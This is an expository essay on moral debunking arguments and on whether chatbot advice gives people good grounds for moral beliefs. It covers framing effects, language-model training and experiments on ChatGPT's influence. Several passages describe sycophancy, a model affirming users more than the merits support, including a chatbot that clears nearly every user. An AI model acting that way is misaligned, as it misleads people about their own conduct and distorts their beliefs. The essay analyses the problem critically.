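# When language models shape moral beliefs: which influences give reason to doubt them

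## How the cause of a moral belief can give reason to doubt it

A debunking argument in ethics is an argument that a person's moral belief is unjustified because of how they came to hold it. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly used such arguments against beliefs shaped by influences such as evolved emotions, a religious upbringing or the order in which an experimenter tells two stories. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a newer influence. People ask them moral questions and form opinions from the answers, and debunking arguments can apply to those opinions too.

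Suppose Ana tells a colleague that a friend is getting divorced, and the friend finds out and stops speaking to her. Ana describes this to a chatbot and asks whether she wronged her friend. The chatbot says no, because she meant well and could not have known that the news was a secret. Ana believes it. Some weeks later, she learns that the chatbot says no to most people who ask whether they wronged somebody.

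This discovery isn't about the divorce or the friendship, so it cannot settle whether Ana did wrong. Whether it should shake her belief depends on how often the chatbot would also clear someone who had done wrong. If most people who ask such questions did nothing wrong, a chatbot that clears most of them could be very accurate. But suppose, with invented figures, that it answers no to 95 of every 100 users who did nothing wrong and to 90 of every 100 who did. If Ana began by thinking it equally likely that she was in the right and in the wrong, the answer she took as a verdict should raise her confidence that she was in the right only from 50 percent to about 51 (95 divided by 185).

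### What a debunking argument establishes

Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, use "debunk" to mean showing that someone's existing reasons for a belief are bad, which leaves open whether the belief is true. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which debunking astrology means showing that its predictions fail. The proper response to a debunking argument in the narrower sense is to withhold judgment. If such an argument works against Ana, she should stop believing that she did nothing wrong, but she has no new reason to believe that she did something wrong. She may also regain her original belief for better reasons, for instance by asking someone who knows both women and doesn't want to please either.

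Kumar and May give the argument a general form, for any belief B and any process P that leads people to beliefs:

1. P is the main basis of B.
2. P is epistemically defective.
3. So B is unjustified.

The first premise is an empirical claim that psychologists can test. Kumar and May use "main basis" to mean more than a contributing cause. If Ana had already concluded from her own reflection that she had done nothing wrong, and the chatbot only made her a little surer, a flaw in the chatbot would give her reason to drop the extra confidence but not the belief. The argument has its full force only when she would not hold the belief without the influence.

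The second premise concerns standards of good belief, so experiments alone cannot establish it. A process is epistemically defective if it is unreliable, is insensitive to evidence, or yields unjustified beliefs in some other way. Wishful thinking and guesswork are defective for almost any subject. For ethics, Kumar and May add processes such as favouritism and jealousy, which are poor indicators of right and wrong. Calling a process defective in this way already assumes something about morality. Someone who says that racial bias distorts verdicts of guilt, for example, assumes that race by itself has no bearing on guilt. The second premise makes this kind of assumption explicit, which answers critics who complain that debunking derives moral conclusions from psychological facts alone. But the argument persuades only if the assumption is more plausible than the belief under attack.

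Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, makes an argument with the same structure, and calls a process "off track" if it does not track the truth. The simplest example is deciding what to believe by flipping a coin, but most off-track processes are far less random. Kahane describes a doting mother who believes that whatever her son does is admirable, and who would believe it equally if he did the opposite. Her opinion is predictable whatever he does, so it carries no information about him. A chatbot that would clear Ana whatever she had done is more like the mother than the coin flipper.

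On some theories of justification, a person may be justified in a belief from an off-track source as long as she doesn't know where it came from. Kahane argues that no plausible theory lets her keep the belief once she does know. Her knowledge of the source is then an undermining defeater, which is information that removes the support for a belief without being evidence for the opposite belief. Kumar and May mention a stricter possibility, that the argument also applies to people who should have known. By Kahane's argument, even if Ana was justified at first, she no longer was once she learned of the chatbot's habit. Her justification was perhaps already weak if she could easily have found out.

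An odd cause does not always give reason to doubt a belief. In Kahane's example, Einstein might never have taken up physics, and so never have believed in relativity, if he had had more musical talent. This does not discredit the theory or his belief in it, because he came to the belief through years of work that responded to evidence. Kahane holds that an off-track cause, one that does not track the truth, debunks a belief only if it leaves no room for truth-tracking processes to contribute. Kumar and May's "main basis" test is less demanding, because a belief can meet it even if a sound process played a minor part.

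A person may form a belief for a bad reason, then look for and find good ones, which may sustain the belief from then on. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalization, where the off-track influence also governs the search, so that the person accepts whatever seems to support the conclusion. The distinction matters for anyone who consults a chatbot, because chatbots usually give reasons with their verdicts. The chatbot told Ana that she meant well and could not have known. She can check both claims against her own memory, and if they are true and enough to clear her, her belief rests on them and no longer on the chatbot's word. But if the tendency that produced the verdict also produced the selection of reasons, she has seen only the considerations on one side, and the friend's may be missing.

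The cause of a belief matters most when the person has no further reasons for it. Most people can't offer a deeper principle to explain why pain is bad; it just seems bad to them. A moral judgment that seems true to a person without being inferred from other beliefs is called a moral intuition. Ethical arguments rely on intuitions at nearly every step, either directly or to test a general principle. If a person believes something on intuition alone, and the intuition turns out to come from an off-track process, the belief has no other support. The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong have both used experiments to argue this point, in different ways.

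### Greene's argument from Switch and Footbridge

Greene built his argument around two imaginary cases that philosophers had discussed for decades. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which stops the trolley but kills him. Most people approve of turning the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

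People may treat the two cases differently because the man on the bridge is a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect of saving the five. This distinction has a long history in ethics. Another possible explanation, less respectable as a moral reason, is what Greene and colleagues (2009) call personal force, which is present when the agent's own muscles generate the force that hits the victim, as in a push. In *Pushing moral buttons*, they found that personal force affected moral judgments, but only when the harm was intended. An accurate description of what people object to in Footbridge therefore has to include both factors.

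Greene (2014), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, distinguished two ways in which scientific findings about moral judgment can bear on ethics. In the first, which he called the direct route, a scientist discovers what a class of judgments responds to. Combined with a moral assumption about what such judgments ought to respond to, this discovery can show that some of them are bad. Greene's simplest illustration, as Lott (2016) reports in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, concerns juries in death-penalty cases. If research shows that their verdicts are sensitive to race, and they ought not to be, then these juries sometimes decide badly.

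Greene's second example challenges a belief that many people would defend. Joe and Jane are siblings who grew up apart, meet as adults and fall in love. They take precautions against having children with genetic diseases, but people still tend to condemn them. According to Greene, the condemnation comes from an emotional response that evolved to prevent such births. He argues that since the danger is absent here, anyone who can find no other reason to condemn the couple ought to stop condemning them. Lott replies that only the search for another reason bears on whether to condemn them, and that the evolutionary explanation adds nothing. He rejects both of Greene's ways of casting doubt on moral beliefs.

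In the trolley cases, the direct route starts from the idea that it cannot matter morally whether a death is caused by muscle or by machinery. If that difference is why people judge Switch and Footbridge differently, they have no good reason to do so. Kumar and May state this kind of argument with a second schema, which targets a pair of beliefs. If a person judges two similar cases differently mainly because of some difference D, and D is morally irrelevant, meaning that it should not affect the verdict, then the person is unjustified in holding at least one of the two beliefs.

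Someone who accepts this argument can restore consistency either by approving of the push or by condemning the switch, so the argument does not show which verdict to give up. Greene saw this difficulty, and he intended his indirect route to resolve it.

The indirect route rests on a theory of how people reach moral judgments. Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick responses, many of them emotional, that arise without conscious effort. The manual mode is slow, deliberate reasoning, which a person can direct at any goal. Greene interprets the evidence, including brain scans of people considering trolley problems, as showing that people refuse to push the man mainly because of an automatic response and approve of flipping the switch mainly through reasoning.

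Neither mode is better in general. Automatic responses are shaped by trial and error, and they serve people well in circumstances like those that shaped them. The experience behind them may be the individual's own, or its effects may be passed on through genes, as a fear of predators may be, or through culture. Greene calls a moral problem unfamiliar if people have inadequate evolutionary, cultural or personal experience with it, and he argues that reliable instincts about such a problem would be a "cognitive miracle". He offers two rough signs of unfamiliarity: the problem arises from recent cultural developments, or people keep disagreeing about it although they seem to agree on the nonmoral facts. He thinks that trolley problems qualify, that people should therefore rely less on their automatic responses to them, and that this counts against the refusal to push. He then favours consequentialism,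 the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, over deontology, which sets rights and duties as limits on the pursuit of good outcomes. Most of the criticism has been of that last step, and the point about experience does not depend on it.

Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, describes more exactly the experience that good intuitions require. He treats all intuitions as products of learning, whether over a lifetime or over the history of a culture or a species. Good intuitions require good data, meaning a set of cases that represents the problems a person will later face. In his example, learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean but not for a frozen lake in Manitoba. Good intuitions also require a good trainer, meaning any mechanism that gives feedback in line with the values that the learner, or whoever judges the result, really holds.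 Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it cannot taste. Every meal is rewarding, so the rat thoroughly learns the wrong behaviour. He suspects that people often learn their intuitions about public controversies in the same way, because their own group rewards them for sharing its opinions whether or not those opinions are correct.

### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument from framing effects

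Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher at Duke University, assumes much less than Greene, who needs a theory of where particular intuitions come from. Sinnott-Armstrong's *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008) appeals to framing effects, which are changes in judgment caused by a change in wording or order that leaves the facts the same. In Switch, for example, people are more likely to agree with pulling the lever when the experimenter describes it as saving the five than as killing the one, even though both groups of participants know that five people will live and one will die.

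Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out this argument in steps. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know this, then the intuitions are justified only if confirmed by inference. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in the circumstances where the effects occur. Framing effects occur in many circumstances, and people ought to know that they do. Therefore, in those circumstances, a moral intuition is justified only if the person has other beliefs from which she could infer it.

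Sinnott-Armstrong's opponent is the moral intuitionist, who holds that some moral beliefs are justified without any such support. He argues that a person may not trust a moral intuition by default, though she may have special reason to trust a particular one. He does not conclude that moral knowledge is impossible. Suppose a batch of thermometers gives different readings in different hands. Any one of them may be right at the moment, but it is unwise to rely on a reading until a second instrument has confirmed it or there is some reason to think that this thermometer is better than the rest.

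The argument has a practical advantage that will matter for language models. It is usually hard to show that a moral judgment is mistaken, because people disagree about which judgment is correct. Demaree-Cotton points out that inconsistency can reveal a mistake without settling that disagreement. If someone would call an act wrong under one description and permissible under another, and the descriptions differ only in wording, one of the judgments must be mistaken. An observer can know this without knowing which one it is or holding any theory of ethics.

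Sinnott-Armstrong's argument depends on how often a frame decides what a person believes, and Demaree-Cotton doubts that the evidence shows this happens often enough. *Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) reports later results that strengthen the case against some moral judgments.

Both arguments concern intuitions, whereas Ana believed that she had done nothing wrong because the chatbot told her so. Her belief rested on deference, which is only as good as the adviser, but the same tests still apply. As with the jury in the direct route, we can check whether the chatbot's answers respond to things that should make no difference. Following Greene's later paper, we can also ask what data and what trainer shaped those answers. Sinnott-Armstrong's demand for confirmation applies to an adviser at least as well as to a gut feeling, though a second chatbot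 may not provide independent confirmation if its developers made it in much the same way as the first.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. To write an answer, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the program. Training sets these numbers in several stages, and the influences that might make a model a bad moral adviser enter at different stages.

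The first stage is training on text. Developers collect a huge amount of writing, including web pages, books and computer code, and run the model through it. At each position, the model computes probabilities for what comes next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. Mathematically, this reduces the average value of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the text that followed. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue almost any text, including sermons and arguments on internet forums.

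At this stage, the model learns to predict what people wrote. Predicting a moral claim lowers the average error if the claim is likely to come next in the document, and its truth makes no separate difference. Plenty of what people have written about morality is wise, and a model that predicts it well will reproduce some of that wisdom. But this training leaves room for framing effects. The model computes its answer from the exact words of a question, so it isn't guaranteed to reach the same verdict when two questions describe the same facts in different words.

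Text training is also one source of homogenization, a loss of variety in what people write or believe because they draw on the same or similar models. Rival developers train on heavily overlapping text, so their models can come to resemble one another, and each model answers a great many people.

A model fresh from this stage is a poor adviser in a more basic way, because it may respond to a question by continuing with more questions. Developers usually cure this by training it further on sample conversations in which an assistant gives helpful replies. Then comes preference training, which adjusts the model toward answers that raters prefer. A rater is a person, often a paid contractor, who compares or scores model answers. In the classic version the rater sees a question with two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices a second program, the reward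 model, learns to give every answer a score *r*, such that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning the comparison, and an answer that leads by two points wins about 88 percent of the time. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Some variants skip the reward model and learn directly from the comparisons. Others replace the human rater with a language model that judges the answers against written principles.

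For mathematics and programming, developers can add training in which the model attempts problems and a program checks the results. A wrong proof fails the check even if it reads well. No program can check in the same way whether Ana wronged her friend. On questions like hers, the feedback comes from somebody's preferences, or from a model that imitates or applies them, so the quality of the trainer, in Greene's sense, depends on who the raters are and what they like.

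Training on human ratings can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or affirm the user more than the merits support. If raters even slightly prefer answers that take the user's side, those answers score higher, and training will push the model toward agreement even if no developer intends it.

The make-up of the rater pool also has an effect at this point, because the score *r* summarizes the choices of the particular people who made the comparisons. Different groups of raters may largely agree on whether a recipe is clear, but pools recruited from different countries or generations might favour different answers on whether an adult child owes her parents obedience, and the scores would differ accordingly.

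Preference training can also increase homogenization. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer one answer to a moral question and 40 percent prefer another. The first answer scores about 0.4 points higher on the formula above. A model trained only to maximize its score would always give the first answer, and users would never see the other. The penalty for straying reduces this effect but may not remove it.

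Developers also choose requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for help building a weapon, and train it on examples in which the assistant declines them. Raters, or models standing in for them, then favour refusing these requests over complying. The training also includes harmless requests that look similar, so that the model does not learn to refuse those too. The same technique can teach a model to avoid taking a position on abortion or euthanasia, or to refuse to argue for an unpopular view. After training, developers and the businesses that use their models can add further limits through instructions that users normally do not see. If a refusal affects what a user believes, it does so by withholding arguments the user would otherwise have read, not by presenting a false claim.

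## What makes an influence on moral belief off-track

According to Kumar and May's schema, a belief is unjustified if its main basis is a defective process. To apply this to an influence such as sycophancy, we need to find out whether the process is defective and how much it contributes to the belief. Four tests can help us answer these questions with evidence. In each test, "output" means whatever the process produces, which may be a person's own intuition or an adviser's verdict.

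- Irrelevance: does the output vary with something that nearly everyone agrees is morally irrelevant?
- Insensitivity: would the output have been the same if the moral reasons had been different?
- Correction: does anything in the process penalize moral error?
- Size: is the influence a main basis of the belief?

### Testing whether a process is defective

The irrelevance test compares verdicts on two versions of a case that differ only in a morally irrelevant feature. Demaree-Cotton gives the example of accent, since whether it is wrong to turn the trolley cannot depend on whether the person describing the case sounds Scottish.

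The main difficulty is changing one feature of a case and nothing else. Some experimenters have compared verdicts on what "John" may do with verdicts on what "you" may do, and counted the difference as a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton doubts that it is one, because respondents know a good deal about their own motives and abilities and nothing about John's. A feature may also look irrelevant only because it is poorly described. Kumar and May mention people who accept affirmative action for black applicants but not for white ones. These people are more likely responding to a history of discrimination than to skin colour.

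Researchers can also pick out the wrong feature. The philosopher Peter Singer compared a child drowning nearby with children starving abroad, and Kumar and May cite an experiment suggesting that people treat the two cases differently merely because of distance. The lecture notes *Debunking Arguments* reject that explanation, citing research by Nagel and Waldmann (2013). Language models make it easier to identify the right feature, because a researcher can put a question to a model thousands of times with one word changed, starting a fresh conversation each time.

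An adviser can pass the irrelevance test and still be useless. Kahane gives the example of a doting mother who would admire her son however one worded the question, but also however he behaved. The insensitivity test therefore involves changing something that matters, such as whether a harm was deliberate, and checking whether the verdict changes too. People often do well on this test. Kumar and May report that people overwhelmingly condemn intentional harms but not accidental ones. They know of no experiment in which rewording or reordering reversed the verdict on someone who deliberately poisons an innocent co-worker.

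Insensitivity comes in degrees. Ana's imaginary chatbot cleared 90 of every 100 guilty users, almost the same rate as for innocent ones, so its verdict raised her confidence to only about 51 percent. If it had cleared 20 of every 100 guilty users, its verdict would have raised her confidence to about 83 percent. To run this test, a researcher needs cases where people agree that the altered fact should change the verdict. Such agreement is easier to find about poisoning than about what adult children owe their parents.

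The correction test adapts Greene's indirect route. It keeps his point about trial and error, that a process is unlikely to be reliable if nothing happens when it goes wrong, and extends it from human instincts to any source of moral belief. It leaves out most of his argument, including the two modes of thought and the support for consequentialism.

Moral errors can be corrected by something that doesn't understand morality. Kumar and May describe a child whose parent punishes her whenever she makes the parent angry. The child will learn something about morality if the parent usually gets angry when people lie, steal or treat others unfairly, even though a parent's temper has no obvious connection with moral truth. In preference training, a low rating works like the parent's anger. The result of the correction test depends on whether raters give low ratings to morally mistaken answers or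 only to unwelcome ones.

A process that fails this test may still produce good answers, as when a language model reproduces moral wisdom from its training text. The result of the test can also differ by subject. Kumar and May argue against Greene that intuitions about property may keep people from dealing with present wealth inequality, while intuitions about autonomy and self-respect correctly identify what is wrong with slavery.

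The size test is whether the person would hold the belief without the influence. When the influence acts through an adviser, this depends on how often it changes the advice and how often the advice changes the belief. Suppose, again with invented figures, that wording reverses a chatbot's verdict on 20 percent of questions, and that 30 percent of users adopt whichever verdict they receive. If the two are independent, wording decides what the user believes in only 6 percent of cases. A large distortion in a model's answers may therefore affect human belief less than a smaller one that users rarely question.

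### The debunker's dilemma

Kumar and May argue that sweeping debunking arguments face a "debunker's dilemma". If an influence is large enough to be the main basis of so many beliefs, there is usually no good reason to call it defective, and if it is clearly defective, it is usually too small to be their main basis. The dilemma applies to arguments against all moral beliefs at once, or against everything a person has learned from chatbots.

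Evolution is an example of a large influence, since natural selection plausibly shaped many moral beliefs. It favoured whatever helped people survive and reproduce. But for a species that lives by cooperation, this probably included a concern for others and for fairness, which most ethical theories endorse. Kumar and May conclude that debunkers have not shown that evolution led moral belief astray.

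Incidental disgust, such as disgust at a bad smell in the room, is plainly no guide to whether an act is wrong, but it hardly affects people's moral judgments. Kumar and May illustrate the kind of result that experimenters report with a 100-point scale of wrongness, on which the average rating might be 5 in the control group and 15 in the disgusted group. Neither group thinks the act is seriously wrong. Kumar and May also cite a meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin (2015), who pooled earlier studies and found a small effect of disgust that disappeared after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

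Kumar and May explain the trade-off by pointing out that moral beliefs are so varied that any influence general enough to underlie most of them will be reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others. Debunking arguments about language models may face the same trade-off. Pointing out that someone believes something because a chatbot told her may identify the main basis of her belief, but taking advice is not a defect in itself. Showing that the chatbot's verdict depended on the order of the options identifies a defect, but perhaps one that rarely decides what anyone believes.

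Kumar and May instead target narrow classes of belief, especially pairs of verdicts that differ for a bad reason. They cite a study of parole decisions (Danziger and colleagues, 2011) in which judges granted about 65 percent of applications after a meal and almost none just before one. If hunger explains the difference, the judges were not justified in treating similar prisoners differently. This doesn't show that judges are too harsh when hungry, since they may instead be too lenient after eating. Kumar and May add that a single study is not enough to support this kind of argument.

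### How often a frame decides a verdict

Kumar and May treat framing effects, like disgust, as a real defect that is too small to debunk much moral belief. They rely on Demaree-Cotton's method for estimating how often framing determines a verdict. If 90 percent of participants call an act right under one description and 20 percent call it right under another, she infers from the 70-point difference that a participant picked at random has a 70 percent chance of giving a verdict that the other description would have reversed. The chance varies by answer, and under the first description it is about 78 percent for those who said "right" (70 of 90) and zero for those who said "wrong".

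One experiment Demaree-Cotton analysed, by Haidt and Baron (1996), concerned a man selling a car. He knows that a third of the cars made in the same year as his break down at 50,000 miles, so he lies to the buyer about the year. Participants judged three versions, in which the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Lying to the friend was judged worse than lying to the stranger by 88 percent of participants when the stranger version came first, but by only 66 percent when the friend version came first. By her method, the order of the stories changed 22 percent of these comparisons.

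Demaree-Cotton collected 30 statistically significant effects, most of them order effects. The share of verdicts that stayed the same ranged from 60 to 96 percent and averaged 80 percent. She left out results that showed no effect, which would have raised the average. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if the believer should put its chance of being wrong as high as 45 percent. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80 percent is probably reliable enough to justify a belief unless there is some other reason to doubt it, though she admits that her intuition about this is not strong.

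However, the 80 percent measures stability, not reliability. Someone whose verdict depends on the frame will still be right under one of the two frames. If both frames are equally common, framing that decides 20 percent of verdicts makes 10 percent of all verdicts wrong. But the 80 percent may include many people who are wrong under both frames, and framing experiments cannot detect their mistakes.

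McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, disputed the estimates May used and argued that framing effects would be a problem for moral judgments even if he was right about their size. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, published a much larger meta-analysis, covering 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. It compared descriptions of gains, such as lives saved, with equivalent descriptions of losses. In the best-known example, a problem by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), a disease is expected to kill 600 people. When told that the safer programme would "save" 200 of them, 72 percent of participants preferred it to a gamble on saving everyone, compared with 22 percent when told that 400 would "die" under the same programme.

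In experiments that showed each frame to a different group, the average effect was *d* = 0.50, where *d* is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. There were signs of publication bias, and correcting for it reduced *d* to 0.22. Suppose that opinions follow a bell curve and that the line between approval and disapproval falls midway between the two groups' averages. A *d* of 0.50 then means that about 60 percent approve under one frame and 40 percent under the other, a gap of 20 points, which happens to match Demaree-Cotton's average. A *d* of 0.22 means about 54 and 46 percent.

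On these figures, the two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than their conclusions suggest. They also studied different material. McDonald and colleagues left out order effects, and more than four fifths of their effect sizes came from the disease problem or close variants of it. The original version asks which programme people favour, a kind of question Demaree-Cotton had excluded because a preference is not a moral judgment.

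McDonald and colleagues raise a stronger objection to Demaree-Cotton's method, that a difference between two groups does not give the chance that a frame decides a particular person's verdict. The difference is a net figure. If a new wording turns 30 people in 100 against an act and 10 in favour of it, approval drops by 20 points although 40 people have changed their minds. The figure would also be the same whether everyone is swayed one time in five or a fifth of people are always swayed, as Demaree-Cotton acknowledges. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tried to address such problems by testing four types of framing effect and comparing each participant's judgments under different frames. Their results strengthened the case against some moral judgments.

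Counting reversed verdicts also misses changes in conviction. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, grants that moral verdicts may be fairly stable, but argues that the effect of framing on the strength of intuitions is a problem for moral philosophy in its own right. It can also be a problem outside philosophy. Someone deciding whether to report a friend's tax fraud may be sure that loyalty and honesty both matter, but unsure which matters more in this case. A frame that makes loyalty feel weightier could settle her decision without reversing her view that both matter.

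How much unreliability is acceptable depends partly on the stakes, as McDonald and colleagues point out. An error rate that would be harmless in a quiz about trolley problems might be unacceptable if mistakes break up families. The number of frames also matters. Demaree-Cotton raises the possibility that people outside the laboratory encounter several at once, though she knew of no research on how they combine. If three independent frames each decided 20 percent of verdicts, at least one of them would decide about 49 percent of all verdicts.

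Framing effects also depend on the kind of question. Kumar and May think that the judgments frames reverse are mostly unconfident ones about tricky dilemmas. People are probably more likely to ask for advice when they are unsure. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside ethics in which framing effects shrank or vanished when people held strong attitudes or were personally involved. People like Ana are often both unsure and personally involved, so we can't tell from either generalization how susceptible they are.

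### Whether the evidence does any work

Even a large effect proves nothing about justification without a moral premise, and some philosophers think the argument's force comes entirely from that premise. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, made this objection to Greene's use of brain scans. He reconstructs the argument against the refusal to push roughly as follows: the emotional process behind the refusal responds to how personal the harm is, which makes no moral difference, so the refusal carries no weight. Berker observes that the argument is just as plausible without the word "emotional". It depends on which features the judgment responds to and whether they are morally relevant. Brain scans may suggest where to look for those features, but the argument does not otherwise need them.

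The same point applies to the inner workings of language models. Finding out which parts of a model are active when it clears Ana would have little bearing on her belief unless it revealed what the verdict depends on. The objection doesn't defeat the irrelevance and insensitivity tests, because they are directly about what outputs respond to. We can tell by reflection alone that the order of two options has no moral significance, but we still need experiments to find out whether a chatbot's verdicts depend on that order.

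Berker makes two further points that matter for these tests. First, a test may describe the influence on a judgment too crudely. He thinks no reasonable philosopher would say it matters morally whether one harms somebody with bare hands or from a distance, but people who defend the refusal to push will deny that so crude a distinction explains their judgment. Second, discrediting one set of judgments does not support a rival set unless the rival does better. If Ana stops trusting the chatbot because its verdicts depend on wording, she has no reason to trust a friend's verdicts more until she has some idea whether wording affects those too.

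Lott's objection to Greene's example of the siblings applies to moral beliefs in general. If a person can give good reasons for a belief, its origins don't weaken those reasons, and if she can't, she should probably give the belief up wherever it came from. But Lott allows that research may show that a judgment depends on something the person herself considers irrelevant. In an example from Greene's earlier work, Alice says she likes the men she dates for their wit and kindness, but she always approves of those over six foot four and never of those below it. She would probably agree that height should not matter so much, but she would not have discovered that it did by looking harder for reasons to like each man.

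Lott has in mind someone defending a moral position, and his dilemma applies less well to someone taking advice. Ana's only reason was that the chatbot said so, and evidence about the chatbot's reliability bears directly on that reason. Lott's objection is stronger when a chatbot offers an argument that the user can assess for herself, because she may then have a reason that does not depend on where the argument came from.

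### The regress

Regina Rini argues that the moral premise is also open to debunking. Yeo, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, explains her objection with an experiment by Liao and colleagues (2012) on a trolley case called Loop. In Loop, the side track curves back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five people if the one person's body did not stop it. Demaree-Cotton reports that 56 percent of participants rejected turning the trolley after reading Footbridge, compared with 34 percent after reading Switch. Unless the earlier case taught them something relevant to Loop, their judgments of Loop do not seem to track the truth.

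That conclusion assumes that the order in which people read about cases cannot affect what is right. Rini thinks that we know this only by generalizing from particular moral judgments, such as our refusal to call an act wrong when we read about it first and permissible when we read about it second. But those judgments also came from some psychological process. If they are similar enough to the judgments about Loop, the debunker has reason to doubt them and must check the process behind them. That check requires further moral judgments, which also need checking. Rini concludes that unless the checking stops somewhere, the debunker can never support the claim that the judgments about Loop are unreliable. *Debunking Arguments* accepts her conclusion and looks for a different kind of argument.

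Yeo replies that we can know that order is irrelevant without generalizing from cases. When someone's verdicts change with the order, we reject at least one of them instead of treating the change as a counterexample to weigh against the confirming instances. Yeo compares the debunker with a person testing whether a cat can recognize spiders. One box contains a spider and another contains a ball of dust, but the tester cannot see which is which. If the cat pounces on each box half the time, the tester can conclude that it is bad at recognizing spiders without knowing where the spider is, as long as the tester knows that the contents never switch places.

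Yeo argues that even if the debunker needs particular judgments, they can be of a kind that has passed the same test. In experiments by Wiegmann and colleagues (2012), the order of the cases did not significantly affect judgments about pushing the man off the bridge. Such judgments might be wrong for some other reason, but no one could meet a demand for proof that they have no flaws.

In the last reply, Yeo accepts the regress and shows that it need not cancel the argument. Suppose that the debunker's justification for the premise about order rises by 0.1. This lowers the justification for the judgments about Loop by 0.1 × *D*, where *D* is the strength of the debunking argument. The judgments supporting the premise resemble those about Loop, so they lose 0.1 × *D* × *S*, where *S* reflects the similarity. The premise then loses 0.1 × *D* × *S* × *B*, where *B* is how much it depends on their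 support. All three factors lie between 0 and 1, so the loss cancels the gain only if all three equal 1. With *D* at 0.5, *S* at 0.7 and *B* at 1, the premise keeps 0.065 of the 0.1 gain.

Even with these replies, a moral premise must be more plausible than the belief it targets. The claim that the order of two stories cannot make an act wrong is more plausible than almost any verdict on Loop. Claims about word choice are usually secure too, provided the words convey the same information. The claim that a model gives too little weight to family loyalty is much less secure, because it may be as controversial as the beliefs it is meant to undermine.

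### Why the mechanism matters

In a later commentary, *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, Demaree-Cotton rejects an assumption behind her earlier estimates, that a defective process must have produced a belief if the belief would have been different without some irrelevant factor. Her counterexample is a participant whom an experimenter makes angry before asking about a moral case. The anger makes the question seem important, so the participant thinks hard about who suffers and whether the suffering is unjust, and concludes that the main character acted wrongly. In a cheerful mood, she would have daydreamed and absent-mindedly judged the act permissible. Although the participant's belief depends on her mood, it rests on careful thought about the victim, and Demaree-Cotton considers it justified.

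In this loose sense, every moral belief depends on many irrelevant factors, including where the believer was born. Demaree-Cotton concludes that debunkers must show how a factor produces its effect. For example, the factor might lead people to reason towards a conclusion they want, or people might use it as an unreliable rule of thumb.

Suppose a stray phrase in Ana's question had prompted the chatbot to describe the divorce from her friend's point of view, and Ana had thought this over and decided to apologize. She would have based her decision on her friend's reasons, even though it depended on the phrase. If the phrase had merely switched the verdict from "no" to "yes", and she had apologized because the chatbot told her to, her belief would have had no better basis than the phrase. So when an output fails the irrelevance test, it still matters whether the irrelevant factor led the person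 to better reasons or changed her belief without them. People can sometimes tell which happened in their own thinking by remembering what they considered. A user who sees only a chatbot's verdict cannot tell, so she still has reason to doubt the verdict if other wording would have reversed it.

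## Whether talking to a language model changes moral intuitions

A flaw in a chatbot's moral advice matters only if the advice changes what people believe. Psychologists have been testing this since soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and in most of their experiments people's answers move toward the advice. It is harder to establish whether their beliefs also change, how long any change lasts, and whether people weigh the chatbot's reasons or just accept its conclusions.

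### How far one piece of advice moves a verdict

In the simplest experiments, participants read a dilemma and a short piece of advice, then give a verdict. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) used Footbridge, in which pushing a man off a bridge would save five people. The 1,269 American participants first read a reply that advised for or against sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT had produced both replies in December 2022 for an earlier study by the same researchers. When the reply was attributed to ChatGPT and included an argument, 70 percent of those who read the case for the sacrifice said it was right to push the man, compared with 27 percent of those who read the case against it.

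This comparison doesn't show how either group would have answered without advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) compared answers with and without advice in Japan. In one survey, 111 people judged Switch and Footbridge without advice. In another, 1,814 people each read advice from GPT-4, attributed to ChatGPT or to an expert, and then answered a single question, which for some was Switch or Footbridge. About half of the people without advice approved of pulling the lever in Switch, and the advice moved answers toward the choice it recommended. In Footbridge, 22.5 percent of the people without advice approved of the push, and the advice made no significant difference.

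The two experiments therefore disagree about Footbridge. Ikeda's had only about 110 people in each condition, so it could have missed a modest effect, but it is very unlikely to have missed one of 43 percentage points. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not affect decisions driven by negative emotions, and that Japanese participants may be especially resistant in this case. The second suggestion could explain the disagreement, but testing it would require a direct comparison between countries.

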